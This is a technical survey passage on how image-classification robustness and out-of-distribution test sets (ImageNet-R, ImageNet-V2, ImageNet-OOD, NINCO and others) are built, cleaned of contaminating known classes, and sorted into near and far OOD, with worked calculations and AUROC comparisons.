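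Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, searched more widely for the images in ImageNet-R. They used mainly Flickr, a photo-sharing site, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon" and others containing words like "origami", "tattoo", "toy" and "plush object". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, picked out the true renditions of each class. Graduate students then checked that each picture had the correct label and showed only one class. The finished set has 30,000 images of 200 classes.

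Choosing 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes made labelling easier. Renditions of strawberries are more common than renditions of radiators, and with all 1,000 classes the annotators would have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. The choice also changed the class mix, so a fair comparison needs ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. ResNet-50's error rate was 7.9% on those photographs and 63.9% on ImageNet-R, a gap of 56 points. Its error rate on all 1,000 classes was 23.9% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, and using that as the baseline would have shrunk the gap to 40 points.

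Corrupted copies avoid this problem because every severity level of ImageNet-C contains the same photographs in the same class proportions, so any fall in accuracy comes from the corruption. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) points out that ImageNet-R has no such pairs of original and altered images. Even though the classes match, a painted lighthouse differs from the photographed ones in medium, viewpoint, background and the sort of lighthouse people like to paint.

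### Repeating the original collection

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) set out to collect ImageNet-V2, a second test set, the same way the ImageNet team had collected the first. They did not damage the images or use a new medium. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period, because cars and mobile phones, for example, have changed in appearance since. They also followed the original search queries to keep the mix within each class similar.

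Mechanical Turk workers then saw grids of 48 candidates with a definition of the class and selected the images that fit it. The grids also included original validation images for comparison. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets of 10,000 images from the same candidates and removed incorrect images from each by hand.

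| Version | Images chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Ten with frequencies spread like those of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Ten with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original test set to 67.0% on MatchedFrequency, the new version that imitates the original most closely. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since the sampling error for 10,000 images is about one percentage point. Years of tuning models to the old test set are also an unlikely cause, because the better models lost slightly less accuracy and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how people annotated the images. They list object size,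 photo filters and unusual poses as possible reasons the new images are harder, but couldn't single one out.

The size of the drop is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that found statistical biases in the construction of ImageNet-V2 and estimated the drop at 3.6% after correcting for them. Selection frequency is a rough measure with only ten workers. An image that 70% of all workers would select has about a one-in-three chance of scoring 0.6 or lower.

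A dataset can also isolate the effect of a single attribute. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts by country, year and camera. They trained models on 2019 pictures from the United States, Mexico and Canada, and tested them on sets that each changed one attribute. Error rates roughly doubled on French shopfronts, while changing the year or camera made little difference.

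### Damage beyond recognition

An inherited label can be correct for the original photograph but impossible to infer from the corrupted copy. Suppose a corruption turned all 50,000 validation photographs into the same grey square. The square would come from each of the 1,000 classes equally often, so p(y|x) would be 0.1% for every class. The labels in the dataset would be unchanged, but the covariate-shift condition that p(y|x) stays the same would no longer hold. If a milder corruption makes a share u of the images unrecognisable, no classifier can expect an accuracy much above 1 − u.

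Tests on people give some idea of where this begins. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), participants labelled 92.9% of clean images correctly. Their accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster under noise. Some distorted images were hard for both. Blur may therefore invalidate more labels than noise of the same severity. Participants in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) did better, scoring 99.3% on the validation part of the test. At the strongest distortions, they were still more accurate than even the networks trained on distorted images.

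*Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) altered the shapes and colours in images. People's median accuracy on the altered images was 73.8%, against 46% to 52% for three networks. People would have misnamed some of the images they got wrong even without the alterations.

Later studies disagree about whether people or networks are better at recognising altered images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) collected 85,120 responses from 90 people and found that the best models beat people's "feedforward" performance, roughly what they recognise in a first quick look, on most of 17 datasets. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) varied 14 corruptions continuously, from the untouched image to the loss of all visible information, and found people further ahead than earlier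 tests had suggested. A benchmark with only a few fixed severities can miss the range where people still recognise the images but networks do not.

*LAION-C* (2025) applies six distortions to ImageNet validation photographs, each at five intensities. It tunes the intensities so that accuracy falls from near-perfect to chance for either people or a particular network, a ViT-B. No model is expected to do well at the hardest level, so a wrong answer there is weak evidence of a fault in the classifier.

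People's failure to recognize an image is an imperfect test of whether its label still holds, because the image can retain information about the class that people can no longer use. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, Baek and colleagues found some very dark and very bright captures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly about 65% of the time, although people may struggle to make out details in them. The same network was right only 20% to 49% of the time on captures that suited human eyes better.

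### Labels open to argument

A tattoo of a dog may be clear even when it is uncertain whether "dog" is the right label. ImageNet's original annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", so they should have rejected a drawn dog that ImageNet-R's annotators would accept. A photograph of a plush dog is harder to judge because it is a photograph, but not of an animal. Both images might suit someone searching for pictures of dogs, but not a kennel counting its animals.

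The two rounds of filtering for ImageNet-R checked that each picture was a good rendition of its class, but they relied on the assumption that a rendition of an object belongs to that object's class. This assumption is reasonable for most drawings, but toys can fit more than one class. ImageNet has a class for teddy bears, so a plush polar bear could be labeled either a teddy bear or a polar bear.

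A change of medium can also remove the feature that defines a class. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, including "red wine", but a black-and-white sketch can't show that the wine is red. AlexNet labelled one such picture "goblet". Wang and colleagues count this as an error, though they concede that part of the picture is part of a goblet.

Some test sets also contain plain mistakes. ImageNet-R reuses line drawings from an earlier dataset, apparently ImageNet-Sketch. Hendrycks and colleagues left out that dataset's "pirate ship" class, whose images were wrong, along with mirrored duplicates and entirely black pictures. One bad class in 1,000 barely changes an average, but this one had passed a manual check.

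Label errors matter more in resampled data, because the drop in accuracy is smaller and has no visible cause. If 5% of the labels in a new test set were wrong, a classifier that is right on 78% of images would score about 74%, and the four-point drop would look like the effect of a shift. The manual review of ImageNet-V2 was meant to prevent this, but it could not remove all doubt because, as Recht and colleagues note, many ImageNet classes have no exact definition. Even the original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in their tests, meaning that 29% of the time a worker did not select an image for its ImageNet class.

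Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set. On the images that were hardest for the models, people did about as well on the new set as on the original. This suggests that, for CIFAR-10 at least, the new labels were reliable and the new images were harder only for the models.

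## How test sets of novel classes are built and cleaned

An image in a novel-class test set must show none of the classes in the label set, but it doesn't need an exact label. Researchers usually take a second dataset whose classes have different names and count every image in it as OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, two digit datasets (MNIST and SVHN), a texture dataset, and Places365, which sorts photographs by scene.

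Classes with different names can still overlap. Tiny ImageNet's "golden retriever" images also fit CIFAR-10's "dog" class, and photographs in Places365's "harbor" class may well show ships, another CIFAR-10 class. Zhang and colleagues remove 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlap with CIFAR's classes. If the golden retrievers had stayed in, a detector would have been penalised for correctly accepting them as in-distribution.

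When a test set of novel classes includes images that show known classes, researchers call those images contamination. Finding them is manageable with ten known classes, but with ImageNet-1K a person would have to look for 1,000 classes in every image, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

### How known classes get in

Many test sets for ImageNet-1K come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains it. Both take their classes from WordNet, a database of English that links each word meaning to broader and narrower ones. A class can therefore be missing from ImageNet-1K and still overlap with one of its classes. Yang and colleagues found "pastry dough" in ImageNet-O, an older test set, although ImageNet-1K has a class for dough. A test class can also be broader than a known one. "Frozen dessert" includes the known class "ice cream", so some of its pictures show ice cream.

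Datasets from outside ImageNet also contain classes that overlap with those in ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-1K includes "agaric", a kind of mushroom, and the Species dataset includes one particular agaric. Textures, a dataset of surface patterns, has the category "honeycombed", while ImageNet-1K has "honeycomb". A program that compares spellings would miss both overlaps.

Other classes differ in meaning but look alike. ImageNet-1K has violins, and ImageNet-21K also has violas, which are slightly larger. Yang and colleagues point out that people can hardly tell the two apart unless they see them side by side. An annotator who sees one photograph at a time will sometimes mislabel them, so the viola pictures probably include violins. Similarly, many pictures of the novel class "basin" could just as well carry the known label "lakeside".

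A picture can also have a correct label that leaves out a known object. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an athlete wearing a T-shirt, where only "T-shirt" is an ImageNet-1K class. Whether this picture is contaminated depends on what the classifier is for. If it should name the main subject, the athlete is novel and a detector should flag the picture, but if any known object counts, "T-shirt" is a correct answer and the detector should accept it. ImageNet's single label per picture doesn't settle which reading applies.

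### What contamination does to the scores

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found severe problems in most of the OOD test sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K. In some, more than half of the images contained an object from a known class. The paper concludes that these images heavily distort the evaluation of detectors.

A short calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let c be the contaminated share of an OOD test set and A the detector's AUROC on the images that really are novel. Suppose the detector scores contaminated images the same way as ordinary ID images. A contaminated image then outscores a random ID image half the time, so

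measured AUROC = (1 − c) · A + c · 0.5

The table applies this to a detector with an AUROC of 100% on the novel images, and includes both versions of FPR@95.

| Contaminated share | AUROC | FPR@95, ID as positive | FPR@95, OOD as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 24% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 47.5% | 90% |

The last column gets worse fastest because the detector has to flag 95% of the OOD set. At 10% contamination, flagging every novel image reaches only 90%. To get the remaining 5%, the detector has to flag half of the ID images that contaminate the set, and a threshold that low also flags half of the ID test images.

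Under this assumption, contamination lowers every detector's AUROC but leaves their order unchanged. The order can change if some detectors respond to the visual style of the OOD set as well as its classes. For example, a half-contaminated set might come from a source with its own photographic style. A detector that responds to classes might have an AUROC of 95% on the novel images and 50% on the contaminated ones, or 72.5% overall. Another that responds mostly to style might get 80% on both. The second detector would rank higher, although it is worse at finding novel classes and tends to flag known ones.

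Choosing images for their difficulty makes contamination worse. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-O as a set of images that models consistently mistake for known classes with high confidence. A picture of dough labelled as the novel class "pastry dough" fits that description, because a model can confidently, and correctly, call it "dough". Suppose 5% of candidate images show a known class, and a classifier is confident about 90% of those but only 10% of the truly novel ones. If a researcher keeps only the images with confident predictions, 32% of the finished set will show known classes.

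Measuring contamination takes much less work than removing it. If 80 of 400 randomly chosen images contain a known class, the contamination rate for the whole set is 20%, give or take about 4 points. Removing the contamination requires inspecting every image or finding a reliable shortcut.

### Building ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from a processed version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes. They first removed whole classes, then individual images.

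| Step | Classes left |
|---|---|
| Remove the 1,000 known classes, their WordNet ancestors and descendants, and everything under "organism" | 5,074 |
| Keep only classes that share a direct parent with a known class | 2,874 |
| Choose by hand classes that people can tell apart from those known classes | 1,000 |
| Remove classes that a coarser reading of the label set would include, and remaining look-alikes | 637 |

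Removing ancestors and descendants excludes "frozen dessert" and "pastry dough", but it misses some overlaps among living things because WordNet doesn't record them all. WordNet classifies organisms both by biological group and by everyday categories such as "herbivore". Cattle are herbivores, but the hierarchy has no link from "cattle" up to "herbivore", so removing ancestors and descendants would leave pictures of cattle in the OOD set. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped the whole organism branch.

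This fix has a major drawback. Hundreds of ImageNet-1K's classes are animals, and new animals are among the most likely novel inputs for such a classifier. ImageNet-OOD contains no nonhuman animals, so it can't test whether a detector would flag a giraffe, which isn't one of the 1,000 known classes. The rule excluding organisms also wasn't applied completely, since the published class list still has nine kinds of people, including astronauts, nurses and beekeepers.

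Comparing all 5,074 remaining classes with all 1,000 known ones would have taken 5,074,000 comparisons, so Yang and colleagues compared each known class only with the remaining classes that shared its direct parent. For "microwave", these include "oven", "hot plate" and "coffee maker", which all come under "kitchen appliance". They judged the resulting 13,831 pairs from example images. They report spending 20 hours selecting classes, or about five seconds per pair if that time covered every pair.

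The shortcut relies on the assumption that classes in different branches are seldom confused. One counterexample is "aqualung", a breathing apparatus that is far from "scuba diver" in WordNet, although nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver wearing it. To catch such cases, Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to find the 1,000 candidate images closest to ImageNet-1K's validation images, and reviewed them by eye. They removed the aqualung class and some individual images from other classes.

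The finished set has 31,807 images, about 50 per class. The final review covered only the 1,000 closest images, roughly 3% of the set, so it couldn't catch everything. It was most likely to miss known objects that are small or in the background, since these have less influence on the features of the whole picture. The set still includes the class "pestle", for example. ImageNet-1K has a class for mortars, and people usually photograph the two together. Unless Yang and colleagues removed those pictures, the set labels some pictures of a known object as novel, as with the scuba divers.

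### Five other test sets

Five other sets appear in OpenOOD v1.5's benchmark for ImageNet-1K. Their makers took quite different routes to novel classes.

| Dataset | Source | How the makers chose the classes or images | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | Classes with short total distances to the known classes in WordNet | 49,000 images in 980 classes, as OpenOOD v1.5 uses it |
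| NINCO | Outside ImageNet | Chosen classes, with every image checked for known objects | 5,879 images in 64 classes |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images, photographs from Flickr | People judged each image separately | 17,632 images with no list of classes |
| iNaturalist | A collection for identifying species | Species outside the label set | Plants |
| Textures | A collection for describing surfaces | Subject matter unlike ImageNet's objects | Close-ups of patterns and materials |

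SSB-hard is part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) built in *Open-Set Recognition* for a neighbouring field that also looks for novel classes. They defined the distance between two classes as the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree. For each candidate class, they added up the distances to all 1,000 known classes. They sorted the candidates by this total and took 1,000 classes for a hard split and 1,000 for an easy one, with 50,000 images in each split.

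Adding up the distances can make a novel class with a very close known neighbour count as easier than one without. A novel class that is 2 steps from one known class and 14 steps from the other 999 has a total of 13,988. Another that is 12 steps from all 1,000 has a total of 12,000, so it counts as harder. Broad classes also tend to get lower totals, because a known class's parent is one step closer than the class itself to everything outside the parent's own branch. Broad classes are also the ones likely to include pictures of known classes, as "frozen dessert" does.

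*Open-Set Recognition* requires only that the chosen classes not be among the 1,000 known ones. ImageNet-OOD also excludes the ancestors and descendants of the known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein list test sets from open-set recognition among those with severe problems.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) built OpenImage-O by selecting individual images instead of whole classes. The images came from the 125,436 test photographs of Open Images, which were collected from Flickr without a fixed list of class names or search tags. Annotators judged whether each photograph was OOD by comparing it with ten candidate categories, and could answer "difficult" if unsure. At least two annotators labelled each photograph independently, and only photographs they agreed were OOD went into the set, about 14% of the pool.

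Asking two people helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. If each then overlooks a known class 10% of the time, both will overlook it only 1% of the time. But they are likely to make the same mistake with classes that look alike, such as viola and violin. They can also miss a known class that isn't on the list of ten categories, though without the list, each person would have had to keep 1,000 classes in mind for every photograph.

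Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") in response to the contamination they had found. They inspected every sample themselves to confirm that it contained no object from a known class. This standard is stricter than requiring a correct class label, and it would exclude the athlete in the T-shirt. It also limits the size of the set. NINCO has only 64 classes, so doing badly on one of them lowers a detector's overall score more than it would on a set with hundreds.

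iNaturalist and Textures lower the risk of contamination by sticking to one kind of subject. A set with nothing but plants has few chances to show a known vehicle or kitchen appliance. The price is variety. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues warn that a set with a central theme, such as textures, is easy to "hack": a detector can do well by reacting to whatever the images have in common. A method that is good at spotting repeating patterns would score well on Textures and might still miss an unfamiliar tool.

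Long and colleagues object that checking by hand is laborious and brings in the checkers' personal judgement. It also changes what the test measures, because labellers who leave out every picture they find difficult keep only the clear cases. A detector may therefore score better on the cleaned set than on the mix of clear and difficult pictures it would meet in use.

### The same source or a new one

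A big advantage of taking novel classes from ImageNet-21K is that the same process produced the pictures of known and novel classes, so they are alike in style, quality and composition. A detector that separates them is probably responding to the difference in class. The drawback is the contamination described above, since the two groups share a hierarchy, annotators and often the same kinds of scene.

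A new source lets researchers choose subjects far from the known classes, but the pictures may then differ in other ways too. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) make this objection to testing ImageNet models on Places. Places images differ from ImageNet's in both class and appearance, so we can't tell from a good score which difference the detector found. They recommend drawing the novel classes from ImageNet-21K, as the Semantic Shift Benchmark does.

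They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on four of CIFAR-10's classes and recorded its strongest activations at four depths. On pictures of the other six classes, the early layers responded much as they did to ordinary test images, and differences appeared only in later layers. On SVHN's house numbers, the responses already differed clearly in the early layers, which respond mostly to edges and texture. A detector could therefore recognise the house numbers as unfamiliar before the network had extracted any information about their class.

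Yang and colleagues extend the objection to hand-checked sets. NINCO and OpenImage-O may contain few or no known classes, but their makers didn't collect the pictures the way the ImageNet team did, and detectors can exploit the resulting hidden differences in appearance. In 2023, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 AUROC points on OpenImage-O but was slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD. That fits the objection, though the two sets also contain different classes, and some classes are harder to detect than others.

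A narrow subject or careful inspection keeps contamination down. A new source only makes a narrow subject easier to find, and it does not guarantee clean data. Places365 came from outside CIFAR and still had 1,305 overlapping images.

Using the same source does not remove every change in appearance, because some changes come with the class itself. ImageNet-OOD's classes include maps and Venn diagrams, which are usually flat drawings with writing on them and look little like ImageNet's photographs of objects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with maps, but say that ImageNet-OOD's pictures on the whole still look more like ImageNet-1K's than OpenImage-O's do.

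Some models have also been trained on the supposedly novel classes. Vaze and colleagues tested a vision transformer that was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then trained on ImageNet-1K. It did unusually well on both of their splits, and they note that it had benefited from earlier training on the "unseen" categories. Any test set drawn from ImageNet-21K has this weakness with such a model, because the model has already been trained on the images, even though their classes are outside its final label set.

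Dividing up a specialised dataset can give the training and test classes a common source with less overlap. Vaze and colleagues did this with CUB, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird, by training on 100 classes and keeping the other 100 for testing. The classes are at the same level of detail, so none contains another. Pretraining can spoil this test too. ImageNet includes some of the same birds, so they pretrained the network on Places instead. The result applies only to new kinds of bird and doesn't show how the detector would handle other objects.

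Small label sets make checking by hand realistic. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD as manually checked sets for ImageNet-1K, along with a much smaller pair of sets drawn from ImageNet. ImageNet-10, the ID set, has ten classes modelled on those of CIFAR-10 but with higher-resolution images. ImageNet-20, the OOD set, has twenty classes similar in meaning to those of ImageNet-10. With only 200 pairs of classes to compare, a person could examine each pair for several minutes instead of a few seconds.

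## How novel-class data are sorted into near and far

After a novel-class dataset is cleaned, a benchmark's makers must classify it as near-OOD or far-OOD, and not all use the same criterion. The first version of OpenOOD lists Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD for ImageNet-1K, which leaves iNaturalist's plants and OpenImage-O's varied photographs as near-OOD. OpenOOD v1.5 classifies both of those as far-OOD. The sorting criterion changed between versions, although the 1,000 known classes stayed the same.

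Researchers classify novel-class datasets as near or far by whether the image style changes along with the classes, by how similar the new classes are to the known ones, or by how poorly detectors perform on the data.

### Sorting by whether the style changes too

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines near-OOD datasets as those with only semantic shift, and far-OOD datasets as those that also have an obvious covariate (domain) shift.

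In their benchmark for MNIST's handwritten digits, for example, the near group contains notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and FashionMNIST (shoes and clothes). Both have a background style similar to MNIST's. The far group contains colour photographs of objects, scenes and textures. A boot is no closer in meaning to the number 7 than a frog is, but the images of the boot and the 7 both show small grey shapes on a plain background.

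A near group built this way keeps detectors from relying on differences in style. Yang and colleagues note that critics found this shortcut in early benchmarks.

In the clearest example, the full-spectrum paper by Yang and colleagues puts CIFAR-100 in the near group for a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, in the far group. A clean photograph of an apple is therefore near-OOD and a blurred copy is far-OOD, although blurring does not change how similar an apple is to a frog or a truck. A blurred photograph of a frog remains in-distribution, because the benchmark counts CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, as covariate-shifted ID.

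The boundary is hard to place because damage comes in degrees. A picture of an apple with a trace of noise looks almost the same as the original, and the word "obvious" sets no threshold for how much noise moves the picture from one group to the other.

The paper's medical benchmark also takes meaning into account. Its classifier detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The near group contains CT scans from a COVID-19 collection and X-rays of bones, while the far group contains digits, textures and everyday objects, which the authors describe as drastically different in look and concept. The CT scans are an odd choice for a novel class because a scan of an infected patient arguably still belongs to the known class "positive", in which case only the imaging technique has changed.

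Few near-OOD datasets have only semantic shift. The near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 comes from the same source as CIFAR-10, an older collection of small pictures called Tiny Images, but Tiny ImageNet does not. Zhang and colleagues claim only that each of their near groups includes a dataset from the same source as the training data.

*FlowCon* (2024) uses the terms almost the other way round. It calls CIFAR-10 near-OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-100 because, in its account, the test pictures have covariate shift and no semantic shift. It reserves far-OOD for semantic shift. OpenOOD also calls this pair near-OOD, but because it treats CIFAR-10's classes as new and the style as unchanged.

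### Sorting by similarity of meaning

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues sort mainly by what the pictures show. Near-OOD pictures show particular objects, such as bottles and apples, as CIFAR's own pictures do, while far-OOD pictures show digits, textures or scenes. Zhang and colleagues add that the far pictures also differ in low-level statistics, so the sorting doesn't separate meaning from style. They cite Ahmed and Courville's *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2020) for three different ideas: that near means hard to detect, that far pictures differ in both meaning and statistics, and that near-OOD data should have minimal covariate shift.

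*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) comes closer to sorting by meaning alone. Its dataset has 3.1 million pictures of small objects in 444 classes. An industrial sorting machine photographed every object in mid-air with the same camera, lighting and blue background. The known classes are always foods, near-OOD means other foods, and far-OOD means things that aren't food, such as glass, stones and cigarette butts. Because the imaging conditions stay the same, a glass shard that is far-OOD here would be near-OOD under the definition in *OpenOOD*.

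The food category is broad, however. One of the paper's classifiers distinguishes seven kinds of almond product, and its near group contains all 380 other food classes, including both blanched peanuts and pasta.

Medical benchmarks tend to sort by body part or type of procedure. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists the groups in OpenMIBOOD, a medical benchmark from 2025. For a model trained on brain MRI scans, other brain scans are near-OOD, and scans of hearts and abdomens are far-OOD. One near set consists of CT scans, and under *OpenOOD*'s definition this change of imaging technique would be a reason to call the set far.

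#### Confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to replace such judgements with a number, the confusion log probability (CLP). It measures how often classifiers mistake the novel pictures for known classes. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) gives a version for each known class k. It starts with N separately trained classifiers and averages the probability they give to class k for a novel picture x:

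c_k(x) = (1/N) · [p¹(k|x) + … + pᴺ(k|x)]

It then averages over all the pictures in the novel dataset D and takes the logarithm:

CLP_k(D) = log( average of c_k(x) over the pictures in D )

A value near 0 means the classifiers nearly always label the novel pictures as class k, and a large negative value means they almost never do.

In an invented example, two classifiers each score two photographs of foxes. They give the first photograph "dog" probabilities of 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, and the second 0.03 and 0.01, which average 0.02. The overall average is 0.05, and its natural logarithm is −3.0. The table adds the known class "cat" and a set of close-ups of striped cloth.

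| Novel pictures | Average probability of "dog" | CLP for "dog" | Average probability of "cat" | CLP for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| Striped cloth | 0.0004 | −7.8 | 0.0006 | −7.4 |

The 2022 paper sets the boundary at an absolute value of 6.5, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.15%. A dataset is far-OOD, like the cloth, if its lowest and highest values are both beyond the boundary, near-OOD, like the foxes, if neither is, and mixed if only one is.

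For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the paper reports values from −7.26 to −7.15, which makes FashionMNIST far-OOD relative to MNIST, but *OpenOOD* classifies it as near-OOD.

Those values correspond to an average probability of less than 0.08% for each digit, or less than 1% for all ten digits together. If the classifiers' only classes were the digits, the ten probabilities would add up to 100%, so at least one digit would have a CLP of −2.3 or higher. The classifiers must therefore have had other classes, presumably the clothes.

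CLP measures how easily a network trained on both digits and boots can tell them apart. But a detector normally works with a classifier trained only on the known classes, here the digits, and that classifier may still be confident that a boot is a 7.

The measure is also sensitive to contamination. If one cloth picture in a hundred also shows a dog, and the classifiers give "dog" a probability of 0.9 for that picture, the average for "dog" rises from 0.0004 to about 0.009. The CLP then rises from −7.8 to −4.7, which moves the cloth class from far to mixed.

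### Sorting by difficulty

For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues switched from sorting datasets by meaning to sorting by how well detectors performed on them. The 1,000 classes are so varied that the team found it hard to say which new classes are near. A new kind of flower, for instance, is close to "daisy" but far from nearly everything else. They put SSB-hard and NINCO in the near group, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O in the far group.

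They also report that near-OOD data remain harder to detect than far-OOD data. In their 2023 results for a ResNet-50, MSP's AUROC was 76.02% on the near group and 85.23% on the far group. This gap can't confirm that new classes are harder to detect when they resemble known ones, because resemblance played no part in the sorting. If a dataset goes into the near group because detectors do badly on it, detectors will do badly on that group whatever its pictures show.

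The sorting did not guarantee every finding. All 19 detectors that Zhang and colleagues applied to the trained ResNet-50 did worse on the near group, although sorting by general difficulty could have left a few exceptions. The pattern also mostly held for a smaller network trained on 200 of the classes and tested on the same novel data, where only one of 20 such detectors, RankFeat, did better on the near group. Its far-OOD AUROC was 38.22%, well below chance.

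The sorting also doesn't determine how fast detection improves on each group. ASH, a detector that alters a network's internal activations before scoring, beat MSP by 10.5 points on the far group and by 2.2 points on the near group. This closed 71% of the gap between MSP and a perfect score on far-OOD, and 9% on near-OOD. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is partly because near-OOD is harder and partly because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data. The second reason would produce the same pattern even if the two groups were equally hard in principle.

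Reporting the groups separately is useful even if their names are misleading. ViM, which combines the logits with the network's internal features, had an AUROC of 72.08% on the near group and 92.68% on the far group. Averaged over all five datasets, its AUROC was 84.4%, compared with 81.5% for MSP. The average alone does not show that ViM was four points worse than MSP on the two hardest datasets.

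### The same datasets under all three criteria

The table applies each criterion to five datasets, including some that were not originally sorted that way. The last column uses MSP's AUROC. The figure for ICONIC-444 comes from the ICONIC-444 paper, and the others come from the cross-domain tests by Krumpl and colleagues.

| Novel data | Known classes | By change of style | By meaning | By difficulty for MSP |
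|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near: same source | Near: also animals and objects | Near: 87.2%, the lowest of OpenOOD v1.5's six sets |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-1K | Near: same source | Near: close in WordNet | Near: 68.3%, the lowest of five sets |
| iNaturalist | ImageNet-1K | Near: ordinary photographs | Far from most classes: plants | Far: 84.8%, the highest of five sets |
| Textures | ImageNet-1K | Far: close-ups of surfaces | Far: patterns, not objects | Unclear: 77.3%, just above NINCO's 76.7% |
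| Objects that aren't food | ICONIC-444 foods | Near: same machine and background | Far | Far: 85.9%, against 79.9% for other foods |

CIFAR-100 and SSB-hard are near-OOD whichever criterion a benchmark uses. For the other datasets, the criterion can change the same detector's published score. In the same ResNet-50 tests, MSP's AUROC averages 72.5% over SSB-hard and NINCO. Adding iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the near group, where *OpenOOD* put them, would raise the average to 78.0%.

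### Whether far-OOD is easier

The CIFAR benchmarks offer a fairer test than ImageNet-1K, because Zhang and colleagues sorted their datasets by content and not by score. They nevertheless treat "near" as equivalent to "hard" and "far" as equivalent to "easy", and they expected far-OOD pictures to be easier to detect. Here are their 2023 AUROCs for three detectors:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
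|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 |
| EBO | 87.58 | 91.21 | 80.91 | 79.77 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 74.98 | 81.70 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training data, far-OOD data are easier to detect than near-OOD data for all three methods. With CIFAR-100, near-OOD data are easier for MSP and EBO, which both use only the logits. MSP's gap of 2.5 points is too large to be explained by chance differences between training runs, since its scores varied by less than half a point over three runs. Both benchmarks use the same four far-OOD datasets.

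A possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has many classes that resemble one another. A CIFAR-100 photograph of a wolf may look like only one CIFAR-10 class, "dog", so a CIFAR-10 network can confidently mislabel it. A CIFAR-100 network may split its probability for a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog between "wolf" and "fox", which makes MSP more likely to flag the picture. A new class can therefore be easier for MSP to detect when it closely resembles several known classes than when it resembles just one. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

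The group averages also hide how much the datasets differ. For a CIFAR-100 network, Krumpl and colleagues report MSP AUROCs of 78.5% on CIFAR-10 and 82.1% on Tiny ImageNet, the two near sets, and between 75.6% and 79.3% on the four far sets. CIFAR-10 is about as hard as the far sets, so most of the reversal comes from Tiny ImageNet.

ImageNet-1K's grouping by difficulty can be tested on networks other than those Zhang and colleagues used when they reported it. The table gives MSP's AUROC in the 2026 tests on a ResNet-50 with newer weights and on two transformers, a different type of network. MNIST and FashionMNIST are in a third group, extreme-OOD.

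| Dataset | Group | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 68.3 | 71.8 | 74.2 |
| NINCO | near | 76.7 | 81.7 | 81.6 |
| iNaturalist | far | 84.8 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Textures | far | 77.3 | 83.3 | 72.2 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 82.3 | 85.8 | 86.9 |
| MNIST | extreme | 78.4 | 90.3 | 42.8 |
| FashionMNIST | extreme | 81.2 | 83.6 | 54.5 |

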